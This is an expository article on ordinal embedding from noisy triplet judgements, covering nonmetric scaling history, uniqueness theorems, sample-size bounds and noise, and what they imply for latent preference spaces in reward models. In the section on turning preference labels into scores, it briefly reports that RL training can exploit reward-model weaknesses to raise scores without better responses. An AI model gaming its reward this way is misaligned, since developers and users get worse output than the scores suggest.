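# Ordinal embedding from noisy triplet judgements, and what it implies for latent preference spaces in reward models

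## Similarity questions, preference labels and the spaces fitted to them

Ordinal embedding methods place items as points in a space using only answers to questions about which items are more alike. Psychologists built the first ones around 1960 to study how people perceive stimuli, and researchers later adopted them for recommender systems and machine learning. Reward models are newer, and developers train them on human comparisons to score the responses of AI systems such as chatbots. These comparisons record which of two responses a person prefers rather than which items are alike, but the two kinds of data are closely related. Some reward models also learn a space containing both the responses and the people who judged them. Whether to trust such a space depends on whether the comparisons were enough to determine it, a problem that ordinal embedding researchers have studied for decades.

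### The triplet question

Suppose a person looks at three photographs of food: a bowl of ramen, a bowl of pho and a slice of cheesecake. Is the ramen more like the pho or more like the cheesecake? Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Learning in an RKHS*, illustrate the triplet question with food photographs of this sort. The answer is a triplet: a comparison of two distances that start from the same item. That shared item, here the ramen, is the anchor. If $d$ stands for distance, the answer "pho" means

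$$d(\text{ramen}, \text{pho}) < d(\text{ramen}, \text{cheesecake}).$$

When people rate similarity on a scale from one to ten, they differ in how they turn an impression into a number, and researchers don't observe that conversion. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019) argue in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* that triplet answers depend much less on the conversion, which also makes it easier to combine answers from many people. They add that both novices and practised observers reportedly find the triplet task quick and intuitive.

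Ordinal embedding is the search for points that agree with a set of triplets. The analyst chooses a number of dimensions and looks for one point per item, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, such that $\|p_i - p_j\| < \|p_i - p_k\|$ whenever people judged item $i$ more similar to $j$ than to $k$. On a line, ramen at 0, pho at 1 and cheesecake at 5 would satisfy the answer above. So would 0, 2 and 10, or the mirror image of either. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) points out that the points can be recovered only up to a similarity transformation (a shift, rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling), because such a change alters no distance comparison.

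The triplets in the example also leave the proportions of the map undetermined. Placing ramen at 0, pho at 1 and cheesecake at 3 satisfies the same triplets as placing them at 0, 1 and 5. The proportions can vary widely with three items, but this variation can shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. The uniqueness theorems for error-free triplets give the precise conditions for this.

### Maps from rank order

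The idea that order alone could yield a map with meaningful distances dates from work at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Earlier methods required the analyst to choose a formula in advance for converting the data into distances. Warren Torgerson's, in 1952, was the first fully workable one. Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, removed the need for a formula. His computer program assumed only that the data were some unknown monotonic function of distance, with similarity falling as distance grew, and it reconstructed the configuration of points from what he called "essentially nonmetric information". Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, quotes Shepard's recollection that the process first converged on 17 March 1961.

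Shepard's procedure had no explicit measure of how badly a map fitted. His colleague Kruskal (1964) supplied one in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*. In the form that Haghiri and colleagues give, this quantity, the stress, is

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \big(d_{ij} - g(\delta_{ij})\big)^2}{\sum_{ij} d_{ij}^2},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the observed dissimilarity of two items, $d_{ij}$ is their distance on the map, and $g$ is any function that preserves order. Kruskal's method alternates between two steps. It holds the points still and finds the best $g$, then holds $g$ still and moves the points to reduce the stress. The denominator stops the method from "improving" the fit by shrinking the whole map to a dot.

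Non-metric multidimensional scaling takes as input a ranking of all the pairwise dissimilarities. Later algorithms accept whatever triplets are available. Many authors now use "non-metric multidimensional scaling" and "ordinal embedding" for the same problem.

### From a preference label to a score

Reward models are trained on answers to a different question: which of two replies a person prefers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a data set of people's feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred the second reply. The comparison records only this preference, not whether the user cared about the correct name, the caution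 or the fuller answer.

The reward model turns many such labels into a score $r(x, y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Usually a language model first converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $\phi(x, y)$, often several thousand of them. A final layer, the reward head, then combines these into one score, in the simplest case as a weighted sum $\eta^\top \phi(x, y)$. To connect scores with labels, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

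$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward about a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data set as probable as possible.

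Developers then use the score to train the language model. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, training can exploit the reward model's weaknesses and raise the score without improving the responses. A mistake in the learned score does practical harm because it becomes part of what the language model is trained towards.

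### The hidden anchor

The link between preferences and triplets is older than reward models and Shepard's program. In 1948–49 the psychologist Clyde Coombs began to develop the ideal point model, for which researchers usually cite his 1950 paper. *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, Tversky's (1992) memoir of his former teacher, describes the model as putting people and options in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, their most preferred position, and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, describe the ideal point as a hypothetical "perfect" item that need not exist among the real ones.

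For a person with ideal point $u$, preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ means

$$d(u, y_1) < d(u, y_2).$$

This has the same form as the ramen answer, with $u$ in place of the ramen. **A preference label is a triplet whose anchor, the person's ideal point, is hidden.** Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) describe the correspondence in nearly these terms in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, and call preferences the weaker but much more common form of feedback. They note that if the ideal points were known, the problem would reduce to learning from ordinary triplets.

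A reward model can be described in the same way if its reward measures closeness, for instance $r_u(y) = -d(u, y)^2$. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of a label from the difference between two squared distances. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) interpret existing reward models this way, with differences in reward in place of differences in distance. They also allow other link functions, which are rules for converting such a difference into the probability of an answer.

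Preference data omit the anchor's position and also any direct judgement of how close items are to one another. In similarity data, any item can serve as the anchor, so people make these judgements directly, but in preference data only people are anchors. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) make this explicit in *Basic Measurement Theory*, where they formalise Coombs's model using a relation that always takes a person first, followed by two stimuli. Labellers never report that response A is closer to B than to C, so any distance between responses in a fitted space is an inference.

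One person's ranking also places almost no constraint on the space. Any ranking fits on a line with the person's ideal at 0 and the options at increasing distances in order of preference. Tversky attributes the model's force to the assumption that everyone shares the space. For example, suppose three candidates lie on a left–right line, with $L < C < R$. A voter nearer to $L$ than to $C$ must be left of the midpoint between $L$ and $C$, and a voter nearer to $R$ than to $C$ must be right of the midpoint between $C$ and $R$. No position satisfies both conditions, so a voter who prefers both $L$ and $R$ to $C$ cannot be on that line. If enough voters rank the candidates that way, either the candidates are in the wrong order or the space needs more than one dimension.

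The correspondence assumes that people have an ideal amount of each quality, which suits some qualities better than others. People plausibly have an ideal length for an answer, beyond which more detail is a nuisance. But Tversky observes that it is natural to assume everyone prefers more money, and factual accuracy in a chatbot's answers is probably more like money. The choice of distance is another assumption. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) gives the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material changes when the price rises from \$50 to \$200. Ordinary straight-line distance cannot capture this because it treats price and material separately. A Mahalanobis metric can, because it weights features and lets them interact, but the weights must then be learned along with the ideal.

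### When data fix an answer

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, up to stated harmless changes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, people prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time, and rewards of 7 and 6 give the same percentage. However many labels we collect, we can estimate that percentage more precisely but cannot tell which pair of rewards is correct. Only the difference between the rewards is identifiable, which is why Liu and colleagues advise either fixing their level by convention or reading the scores only relative to one another.

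That freedom does not affect the ranking of the two responses, but other freedoms can matter. Someone who picks the longer of two answers 73 per cent of the time might have an ideal length far beyond the longer answer, or a nearer ideal but a stronger concern for length. These explanations imply different choices when a third, much longer answer is offered. Distinguishing them requires a different question, however many times the original one is repeated.

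### Three things called noise

Researchers use the word "noise" for at least three departures from tidy data, and the remedies have little in common.

Flip noise consists of independent random errors that reverse a correct answer with probability below one half, as when a tired person clicks the wrong item. Tatli and colleagues assume errors of this kind, and let the error rate vary between triplets because some questions are harder. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer makes a wrong result less likely. With an error rate of 30 per cent, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 22 per cent of the time, and this figure keeps falling as more answers are collected.

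Disagreement between people is persistent if it remains when the same people answer again. Suppose 100 people each compare a short response with a long one, and 60 choose the short one. Perhaps 60 of them always prefer short responses and 40 always prefer long ones. Or perhaps each of the 100 picks the short response 60 per cent of the time. A single-score Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap, about 0.4, in both cases. Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish them, since nobody would change their answer in the first case and nearly half would in the second. In the first case, averaging the answers gives a precise estimate of the split but hides the two groups. Chen and colleagues object to standard reward modelling because it treats disagreement as noise around one universal preference, while real people differ in systematic ways.

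In the last case, one person answering carefully can still give triplets that no embedding satisfies. Suppose the items are lemon sorbet, a lemon tart and ice cream in a pastry cone. Someone may find the sorbet more like the tart (both lemon), the tart more like the cone (both pastry) and the cone more like the sorbet (both frozen). Each answer is sensible, and the person may give the same ones next week. But the first answer makes the sorbet–tart distance shorter than sorbet–cone, the third makes sorbet–cone shorter than tart–cone, and the second makes tart–cone shorter than sorbet–tart. Together they require the sorbet–tart distance to be shorter than itself, so the set of triplets is not realizable in any number of dimensions. Random errors can also produce cycles like this, but those tend to disappear when the questions are repeated, whereas this one persists because the person attends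 to a different feature when the anchor changes.

### What people want from the space

A latent space can be used to predict a user's preferences. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal and colleagues (2019) start with a map of items, which could come from earlier triplets, and use a user's choices to locate that user on it. Chen and colleagues aim to do the same with a reward model. After training the shared part of their model, they fit only a new user's position from some comparisons the user answers, then use that position to predict the user's preferences for responses the user has never seen.

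The other use is interpretation. Shepard offered his program as a way to make the structure beneath psychological data explicit, and Xu and Davenport, like Chen and colleagues, count interpretability among the advantages of ideal points. Interpretation requires more from the data than prediction does. Many different maps can predict a preference correctly, because they only need to place the preferred response closer to the user, whereas a statement such as "this group of users sits at the cautious end" is about the map itself. Massimino and Davenport remark that most work on ranking aims to find the correct order for a user and doesn't guarantee the user's position. Two maps can agree on every comparison in the training data and still put the same user in different places. They may also disagree about what that user would choose when the responses are unlike the ones people have labelled.

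## What error-free triplets determine

Even if people answer every possible triplet question correctly, the answers constrain the positions of a handful of items very little. If the ramen is at 0 on a line and the pho is at 1, the cheesecake can be anywhere above 2. Three items allow only three questions, one with each item as the anchor, and the answers are the same whether the cheesecake is at 2.1 or 2,000.

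Now suppose the cheesecake is really at 5, and add a curry at 1.8 and a rice pudding at 2.8. Hold the ramen at 0 and the pho at 1, and let $c$, $p$ and $x$ stand for the unknown positions of the curry, the pudding and the cheesecake. Several of the new answers limit where the cheesecake can go:

- The pho is nearer to the curry than to the ramen, so $c < 2$.
- The curry is nearer to the pudding than to the ramen, so $p < 2c$, which is below 4.
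- The pudding is nearer to the cheesecake than to the ramen, so $x < 2p$, which is below 8.
- The pho is nearer to the ramen than to the pudding, so $p > 2$.
- The pudding is nearer to the pho than to the cheesecake, so $x > 2p - 1$, which is above 3.

Adding two items has narrowed the cheesecake's possible positions from everything above 2 to those between 3 and 8. Each answer puts the anchor on one side of the midpoint between two other items, and more items supply more midpoints. In a plane, the midpoint becomes a dividing line. But no finite number of items determines the positions exactly, because if every answer is a strict inequality, each point can move slightly without reversing any of them.

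### The uniqueness theorem

Researchers conjectured in the 1960s that the remaining freedom in the embedding disappears as the number of items grows. Shepard argued for this in 1966 by supposing that the items fill the whole space. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, retrace his argument that a map preserving the order of distances must send spheres to spheres. The only maps that do this are similarity transformations and maps involving an inversion, which turns space inside out around a sphere and changes the order of distances. Shepard took for granted that the items' new positions also fill the whole space.

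Real data sets are finite, and a proof for finite sets came almost fifty years later. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* that a large finite set of points can be approximately reconstructed from comparisons of any two distances, including pairs with no item in common. Arias-Castro then extended the result to triplets and simplified the proof.

The triplet theorem concerns a region $U$ of $d$-dimensional space that is bounded, connected (all in one piece) and open (with full $d$-dimensional thickness, like a disc without its rim). The items must be dense in $U$, which means that they come arbitrarily close to every place in it. Let $\phi$ be a map that gives each item a new position in $d$-dimensional space and respects the triplets:

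$$\|x-y\| < \|x-z\| \;\Rightarrow\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\| \le \|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|.$$

Then $\phi$ is a similarity transformation. (The condition allows ties, so we have to exclude the map that sends every item to one point.) The same conclusion holds if $\phi$ respects only the triplets whose three items lie close together.

Density requires infinitely many items, but the theorem has a finite counterpart. For any embedding of $n$ items that respects all their triplets and stays within a fixed bounded area, the largest discrepancy from the nearest similarity transformation tends to zero as the items fill $U$. For triplets, Arias-Castro's guarantee excludes items in sharp corners of $U$, which a ball of some fixed radius cannot reach without crossing the boundary. If the boundary is smooth, the guarantee covers every item.

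### Why order is enough

The first step of the proof is to infer how distances compare when no single triplet compares them. For example, if triplets show that $ab$ is shorter than $bc$, and $bc$ is shorter than $ce$, then $ab$ is shorter than $ce$. Many such chains exist when the items are dense. Kleindessner and Luxburg proved, in a lemma that Arias-Castro uses, that a map that respects all triplets within a ball also preserves the order of all distances within a ball with the same centre and a quarter of the radius.

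Next, the proof rules out tearing, where neighbouring items land far apart. It uses packings, which are sets of points that are all at least a given distance apart. Suppose two items 0.01 apart landed 0.5 apart. A unit square can hold thousands of items that are all more than 0.01 apart. A map that preserves the order of distances would have to place all of these items at least 0.5 apart too, and a bounded area of similar size cannot hold thousands of points that far apart. Nearby items must therefore stay close. With only triplets, Arias-Castro builds the packing from a row of items with slowly growing steps. Neighbouring steps share an item, so a triplet can compare them. This gives a weaker bound, but it still implies that the map is continuous.

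By continuity, if $y$ and $z$ are equally far from $x$, their new positions must be equally far from the new position of $x$. Otherwise, shifting one item slightly would produce a triplet whose order the map reverses. In a plane, equilateral triangles therefore stay equilateral. When two of them lie on opposite sides of a shared edge, the midpoint of that edge is also the midpoint between their outer corners. After mapping, both triangles are still equilateral and still share an edge, so the midpoint of that edge is again halfway between the outer corners. In higher dimensions, the argument uses tetrahedra and their analogues.

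A continuous map that preserves midpoints also preserves quarter points, eighths and so on, so it keeps straight lines straight and preserves proportions along them. It can't stretch one direction more than another, because that would make some equal distances unequal, so within each small ball it is a similarity transformation. Overlapping balls must share the same transformation. Because $U$ is connected, a chain of overlapping balls joins any two of its points, so the same transformation applies throughout $U$.

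The finite case follows by contradiction. Suppose that, however many items we add, some embedding respects the triplets but differs from every similarity transformation by at least a fixed amount. From this sequence of embeddings, we can select a subsequence in which each item's position converges. The limiting map respects the triplets on a dense set of items, so it is a similarity transformation, and by the packing bound the embeddings converge to it uniformly. This contradicts the fixed discrepancy. The argument proves that the error vanishes as the number of items grows, but it doesn't establish how many items are needed for a given accuracy.

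### How quickly the slack shrinks

For a rate, Arias-Castro measures how well the items cover the region by $\varepsilon_n$, the greatest distance from any place in $U$ to its nearest item. If comparisons of any two distances are available, every embedding $\phi_n$ that respects them has a similarity transformation $S_n$ with

$$\max_i \|\phi_n(x_i) - S_n(x_i)\| \le C\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $C$ depends on the region, its dimension and the size of the area that holds the embedding. Halving the largest gap halves the guaranteed error. For triplets, Arias-Castro could obtain only a rate of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}$, so halving the guaranteed error requires a gap one quarter the size. Gaps also close slowly in high dimensions, since $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the gap takes about four times as many items in a plane and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

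On a line, triplets do almost as well as comparisons of any two distances. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, prove this by repeated halving. Suppose the items lie between 0 and 1, with one at each end, and no place on the line is further than $\alpha$ from an item. Take any other map that respects the triplets, and rescale it so that the end items are again at 0 and 1. The first item past one half is nearer to 1 than to 0, so it must also lie past one half in the new map. The first item past the midpoint between 0 and that item must lie past one quarter, and so on. Each halving adds at most about $2\alpha$ to the possible error, and roughly $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ halvings get down to the size of the gaps. The same argument from the other end bounds errors in the opposite direction, and no item can be off by more than

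$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\tfrac{1}{\alpha} + \tfrac{3}{2}\right).$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.16. For $\alpha = 0.001$, it is about 0.023.

Ellenberg and Jain also show that this rate is nearly the best possible. They use existing sets of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced members. If items sit at these positions, none lies exactly midway between two others, so every answer holds with some margin. All the items can then shift by almost as much as $\alpha$ without reversing an answer.

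The best rate for triplets in higher dimensions is unknown, but simulations suggest that the proven rate is very pessimistic. Ellenberg and Jain placed between 10 and 45 points at random in cubes of one to five dimensions, recorded every triplet and fitted new maps to the triplets. For each set of points, they made ten maps and kept the one with the most badly displaced point. The average error fell roughly as $n^{-2}$ or slightly faster in every dimension, so doubling the number of items cut it to about a quarter. Under the $\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}$ guarantee, doubling the items in five dimensions would reduce the error by only about 7 per cent. They call their results "very modest evidence" because the fitting algorithm may miss the maps that satisfy the same triplets but are furthest from the original points. They also show that faster improvement is unlikely, because among randomly placed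 items, some item can almost always move by about $n^{-2}$ without changing any answer.

### Gaps and separate clusters

The same paper gives a simple example in which triplets can't determine the size of a large gap. Half the items lie between −0.1 and 0.1 on a line, and the other half lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Sliding the second group 1,000 units to the right changes no triplet, because every item is still nearer to its own group than to the other and still ranks the members of the other group in the same order. Adding more items within each group doesn't determine the gap either.

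Ellenberg and Jain compare this to asking people about a mixture of colours and animals. People will reliably answer that red is more like blue than like bird. But a map that contains all three must put bird at some definite distance from red, perhaps ten times as far away as blue, and Ellenberg and Jain think we should neither expect nor want the method to give us that number.

In two or more dimensions, triplets do determine the distance between clusters. Arias-Castro and colleagues showed that the region need not be connected, as long as the items are dense in one patch. The earlier theorem fixes the shape of the patch, and comparisons with items in the patch then locate everything else. Suppose the colours fill a patch of a plane and bird lies somewhere outside it. Around any spot in the patch, there are pairs of colours on opposite sides of the spot that are equally far from bird. The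 line joining such a pair is at right angles to the direction of bird, so the pair fixes a line through the spot on which bird must lie. Repeating this at a second spot gives a second line, and the two lines cross at bird. If the items all lie on a line, there is no second direction to use, so the distance between clusters remains undetermined.

This may not help much with finitely many items. If the patch is 0.2 wide and bird is 10 units away, the lines of sight meet at an angle of about one degree. An error of a tenth of a degree in that angle moves bird's estimated position by almost one unit. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that each item's position converges, but they give no rate that holds for all items at once in this setting. Distances between well-separated clusters are therefore likely to be among the least reliable features of a fitted map, even with perfect answers.

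Smaller gaps seem to matter much less. In another simulation, Ellenberg and Jain left an empty square in one corner of the area. Its sides had length $n^{-1/3}$, which is a third of the area's width for 27 items. The error still fell at roughly the $n^{-2}$ rate.

### When the anchors are people

Error-free comparisons can locate a person as well as an item. Suppose the responses have known positions and are dense in some patch of a space with at least two dimensions. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that a person's complete, error-free ranking of the responses then determines the person's ideal point, even if it lies outside the patch. The ranking gives the direction of the ideal point from different places in the patch, and lines drawn in those directions cross at the ideal point. The result fails in one dimension. If responses differ only in length, someone whose ideal is longer than every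 response will rank them from longest to shortest, however far away the ideal is.

Preference data usually leave the positions of both people and responses unknown. Psychologists call the task of finding both at once internal unfolding. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that rankings can determine these positions in the limit of infinitely many people and responses, even though nobody has judged how similar the responses are to one another. If people and responses both fill some shared open patch of the space, the rankings determine the people's positions up to a similarity transformation. The same transformation applies to the responses if their region is convex (has no dents or holes), or if the people's region covers every point between responses.

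Hidden anchors alone therefore don't make a latent space unidentifiable. But the theorem assumes that every person ranks every response without error, and that responses exist arbitrarily close to many people's ideals. A data set in which each person compares a handful of responses is far from meeting these assumptions. According to the paper, internal unfolding is also known to be difficult in practice, and the theorem provides no method for computing the map.

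### Spaces of the wrong kind

All of these results assume that the items occupy a Euclidean space and that the analyst fits the right number of dimensions. One extra dimension is enough to make the embedding non-unique, because a line of items can be bent into a half circle without changing the order of the distances.

If any metric were allowed, there would be almost nothing to recover. *Ordinal spaces* (Keller and Petrov, 2024) shows that any consistent ranking of the distances among finitely many items fits a metric in which all the items are nearly the same distance apart. For example, the ten distances among five items can be given the values 1.01, 1.02 and so on up to 1.10, in order of rank. Any two of these values add up to more than any third, so they satisfy the triangle inequality and are valid distances. They preserve the ranking but not any tight clusters or remote outliers in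 the original distances.

Ordinary Euclidean space has the same weakness if it has enough dimensions. Keller and Petrov also prove that any $n+1$ items with a consistent ranking of distances fit in $n$ dimensions. The order of the distances gives information about their sizes only when the items greatly outnumber the dimensions, so a perfect fit for 20 items in 19 dimensions is no evidence that the space is real.

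### Points on a sphere

Some methods place items on a sphere and compare them by the angles between them. The Euclidean theorems don't cover this case directly, because points on a sphere never fill an open region of the surrounding space. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) shows that error-free triplets determine the items' positions up to a rotation or reflection if the items become dense in an open patch of an ordinary or higher-dimensional sphere. As before, this excludes the map that sends every item to one point.

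The scale is no longer free when every point must stay on a sphere of radius 1. The fixed radius prevents the whole map from being enlarged, and curvature prevents a small patch of items from spreading over more of the sphere. On a flat plane, every equilateral triangle has corners of 60 degrees, whatever its size. On a sphere, larger equilateral triangles have wider corners, measuring about 70.5 degrees when each side spans 60 degrees of arc and 90 degrees when each side spans 90. Coda and Arias-Castro show that a map respecting the triplets keeps equal distances equal and preserves the angles around a point. An equilateral triangle must therefore keep its corner angles, which fix its size.

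A circle is different because it has no surface on which to draw a triangle. If all the items lie within a half circle, halving every angle leaves the triplets unchanged. For example, items at 0, 60 and 180 degrees give the same answers as items at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. The triplets determine a unique arrangement only when the items are dense in an arc that extends beyond a half circle at both ends.

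## How many noisy triplets are needed, and which errors average out

With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ triplet questions, because each item can be the anchor for every pair of the others. For 100 items, that makes 485,100 questions. Answering one every five seconds would take four weeks without a break, and some of the answers would be wrong. The uniqueness theorems assume that we have every answer and that all of them are correct. In practice, researchers collect a small fraction of the answers, and how many they need depends on what they want to do with them. Deducing every remaining answer with certainty takes more data than predicting most of them, and a map that predicts well can still have the wrong distances.

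### Counting the possible maps

Jamieson and Nowak's *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (2011) derives a minimum number of triplet judgements needed to deduce every answer. The argument adds items to the map one at a time. If $k$ items are in place and we know their exact positions, placing the next item requires at least finding the order of its distances to those $k$ items. The lines midway between pairs of placed items divide the space into cells, and every position within a cell gives the same ranking.

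Ten items have 3,628,800 possible rankings, but ten points in general position in a plane produce only 916 cells. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^9 = 512$ cells, so we need at least ten questions to be sure of finding the right one.

In $d$ dimensions the number of cells grows roughly as $k^{2d}$, so the number of questions must grow at least as $d \log k$. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that well-chosen questions come close to this, needing slightly more than $d \log k$ on average. Adding up the minimum over all the items gives a total of order

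$$dn \log n.$$

Knowing the exact positions can only make the task easier, so the minimum also holds when they are unknown. For 100 items in five dimensions, $dn \ln n$ is about 2,300, or half a per cent of all the triplets, though the argument does not determine the constant that multiplies it.

Jamieson and Nowak conjectured that about this many questions are enough if each one is chosen based on the answers so far. Their algorithm skips any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. In simulations with up to 30 items and three dimensions, it needed far fewer questions than sorting all the other items by distance from each anchor.

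Random questions do much worse at this task, and the number required grows as $n^3$, as does the total number of triplets. A cell in $d$ dimensions has at least $d$ walls, and each wall corresponds to one particular question. If the sample omits that question, the cell on the other side of the wall remains possible. In five dimensions, a random sample must contain about 87 per cent of all the questions about the new item to have an even chance of including five particular ones. But the omitted questions are often near ties, where two items are almost equally far from the anchor, so missing them does little harm if the goal is only to predict most answers.

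### Predicting answers from noisy triplets

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, studied random questions with unreliable answers. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between items $i$ and $j$. With the logistic link function $f$ of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone judges $i$ more similar to $j$ than to $k$ is

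$$P(i \text{ more similar to } j) = f(D_{ij} - D_{ik}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{D_{ij} - D_{ik}}}.$$

Their method fits the Gram matrix $G$ instead of the coordinates. Its entry $G_{ij}$ is the inner product of the positions of $i$ and $j$, measured from the centre of the map. The Gram matrix determines the map up to rotation and reflection, and it turns each comparison into a simple sum:

$$D_{ij} - D_{ik} = G_{jj} - 2G_{ij} - G_{kk} + 2G_{ik}.$$

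This expression is linear in $G$, so fitting the logistic model is a convex problem, and any local minimum is also a global one. The Gram matrix of a $d$-dimensional map has rank at most $d$, but imposing that limit would make the problem non-convex. Jain and colleagues instead limit the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the total squared distance of the items from the centre. They also require every entry to have absolute value at most $\gamma$, so no item can be further than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ from the centre.

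They measure prediction by the risk $R$, the average loss on a new random triplet. Let $|S|$ be the number of triplets collected, $\hat{G}$ the fitted matrix and $G^*$ the true one. The constant $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R(\hat{G}) - R(G^*) \le 8L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{18\,dn\log n}{|S|}} + L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{288\log(2/\delta)}{|S|}}.$$

Collecting triplets in proportion to $dn \log n$ is enough to keep the excess risk constant as the problem grows. Halving the excess risk takes four times as many triplets. Random questions therefore suffice for prediction when their number grows as $dn \log n$, the rate Jamieson and Nowak found to be the minimum for deducing every answer.

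### A scaling, not a budget

It is tempting to conclude that 2,300 answers will do for 100 items in five dimensions. The bound's own constants give a very different figure. Take $L = \gamma = 1$ and aim for an excess risk of 0.1, where pure guessing has a logistic loss of 0.69. Even ignoring the small term with $\delta$, the bound requires

$$|S| = \frac{8^2 \times 18 \times dn\ln n}{0.1^2} \approx 265 \text{ million}.$$

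That means drawing each of the 485,100 triplets about 550 times.

Researchers have managed with far fewer triplets than the bound requires. In *Landmark Ordinal Embedding*, Ghosh, Chen and Yue (2019) fitted five-dimensional maps of 100 images of handwritten digits to $200\,n\ln n$ triplets, after reversing 15 per cent of the answers at random. That is about 92,000 triplets, or roughly one for every 2,900 the bound requires. However, they judged the maps by how well clusters of images matched the digits, rather than by excess risk.

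The bound is loose partly because it must cover the worst case and partly because the proof loses a constant factor at several steps. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, found a larger source of looseness. If no item is further than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ from the centre, the total squared distance from the centre is at most $\gamma n$, rather than the $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma n$ allowed in the 2016 calculation. With this tighter limit, the number of triplets is of order $\gamma n \log n$, without the factor $d$, and the bound falls from 265 million triplets to about 53 million.

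The dimension $d$ can still affect the number of triplets needed, because $\gamma$ can depend on it. If the items are equally spread out in every dimension, their squared distances from the centre grow in proportion to $d$, and $\gamma$ has to grow too. The 2017 paper also reports simulations of a closely related problem, in which the items have known features and the analyst learns how to weight them. In those simulations, the number of triplets needed for a fixed relative accuracy grew linearly as the dimension of the metric rose from 1 to 10.

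These formulas are useful for judging how the number of answers needed grows with the number of items, but not for deciding how many answers to collect. Going from 100 items to 1,000 multiplies $n \ln n$ by 15, while the number of possible triplets increases about a thousandfold.

### What noise reveals about distance

We learn from an error-free answer which of two items is closer to the anchor, but not by how much. Noisy answers can contain more information if we know the link function. Under the logistic link, if people call the ramen more like the pho 73 per cent of the time, the two squared distances differ by 1. Doubling every distance would make people more consistent, so these percentages also fix the overall scale of the map, which error-free triplets leave open.

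Jain and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. The mean squared error in the estimated differences $D_{ij} - D_{ik}$ is at most

$$\frac{R(\hat{G}) - R(G^*)}{2C_f^2},$$

where $C_f$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of differences that the model allows. The logistic curve has a slope of ¼ at a tie and flattens as the answers become more certain. For $C_f$, the paper uses the value $\tfrac14 e^{-6\gamma}$.

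The flattening makes large differences hard to measure. People choose the nearer item 99.75 per cent of the time when two squared distances differ by 6, and 99.97 per cent of the time when they differ by 8. A set of 1,000 answers would typically contain two or three reversals in the first case and none in the second, so it takes thousands of answers to distinguish the two reliably. A few dozen answers are enough to distinguish a difference of 2 from a tie.

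If the slope were ¼ everywhere, an excess risk of 0.1 would limit the mean squared error to 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the factor $e^{-6}$ lowers the slope to about 0.0006, and the limit rises to about 130,000. This limit is uninformative, because items within 1 unit of the centre have squared distances that differ by at most 4. So even 265 million draws, which are enough to guarantee fairly good predictions, give no guarantee about distances. The exponent $6\gamma$ is pessimistic, but under any analysis, the answers of people who almost never err reveal little about how large a clear difference is.

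The recovered sizes also depend on assuming the right link function. Suppose someone follows the logistic curve but answers one question in ten at random through inattention. An analyst who assumes the plain logistic link will estimate true differences of 1 and 6 as about 0.9 and 2.9. The order is still right, but the proportions of the map are wrong, and collecting more answers won't correct them.

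### The constant that differences leave out

Even if we knew every difference $D_{ij} - D_{ik}$ exactly, we could add the same constant to all the squared distances between items without changing any difference. This is the only freedom left, because chains of differences connect every pair of items, so a single known squared distance would give us all the others.

Adding a constant $c$ to the squared distance between every pair of items is equivalent to giving each item its own extra dimension and moving it $\sqrt{c/2}$ along that dimension. For 100 items, the new map could need as many as 99 dimensions. If we know the true map has only a few, we can rule out the new one, and Jain and colleagues show how to find the constant.

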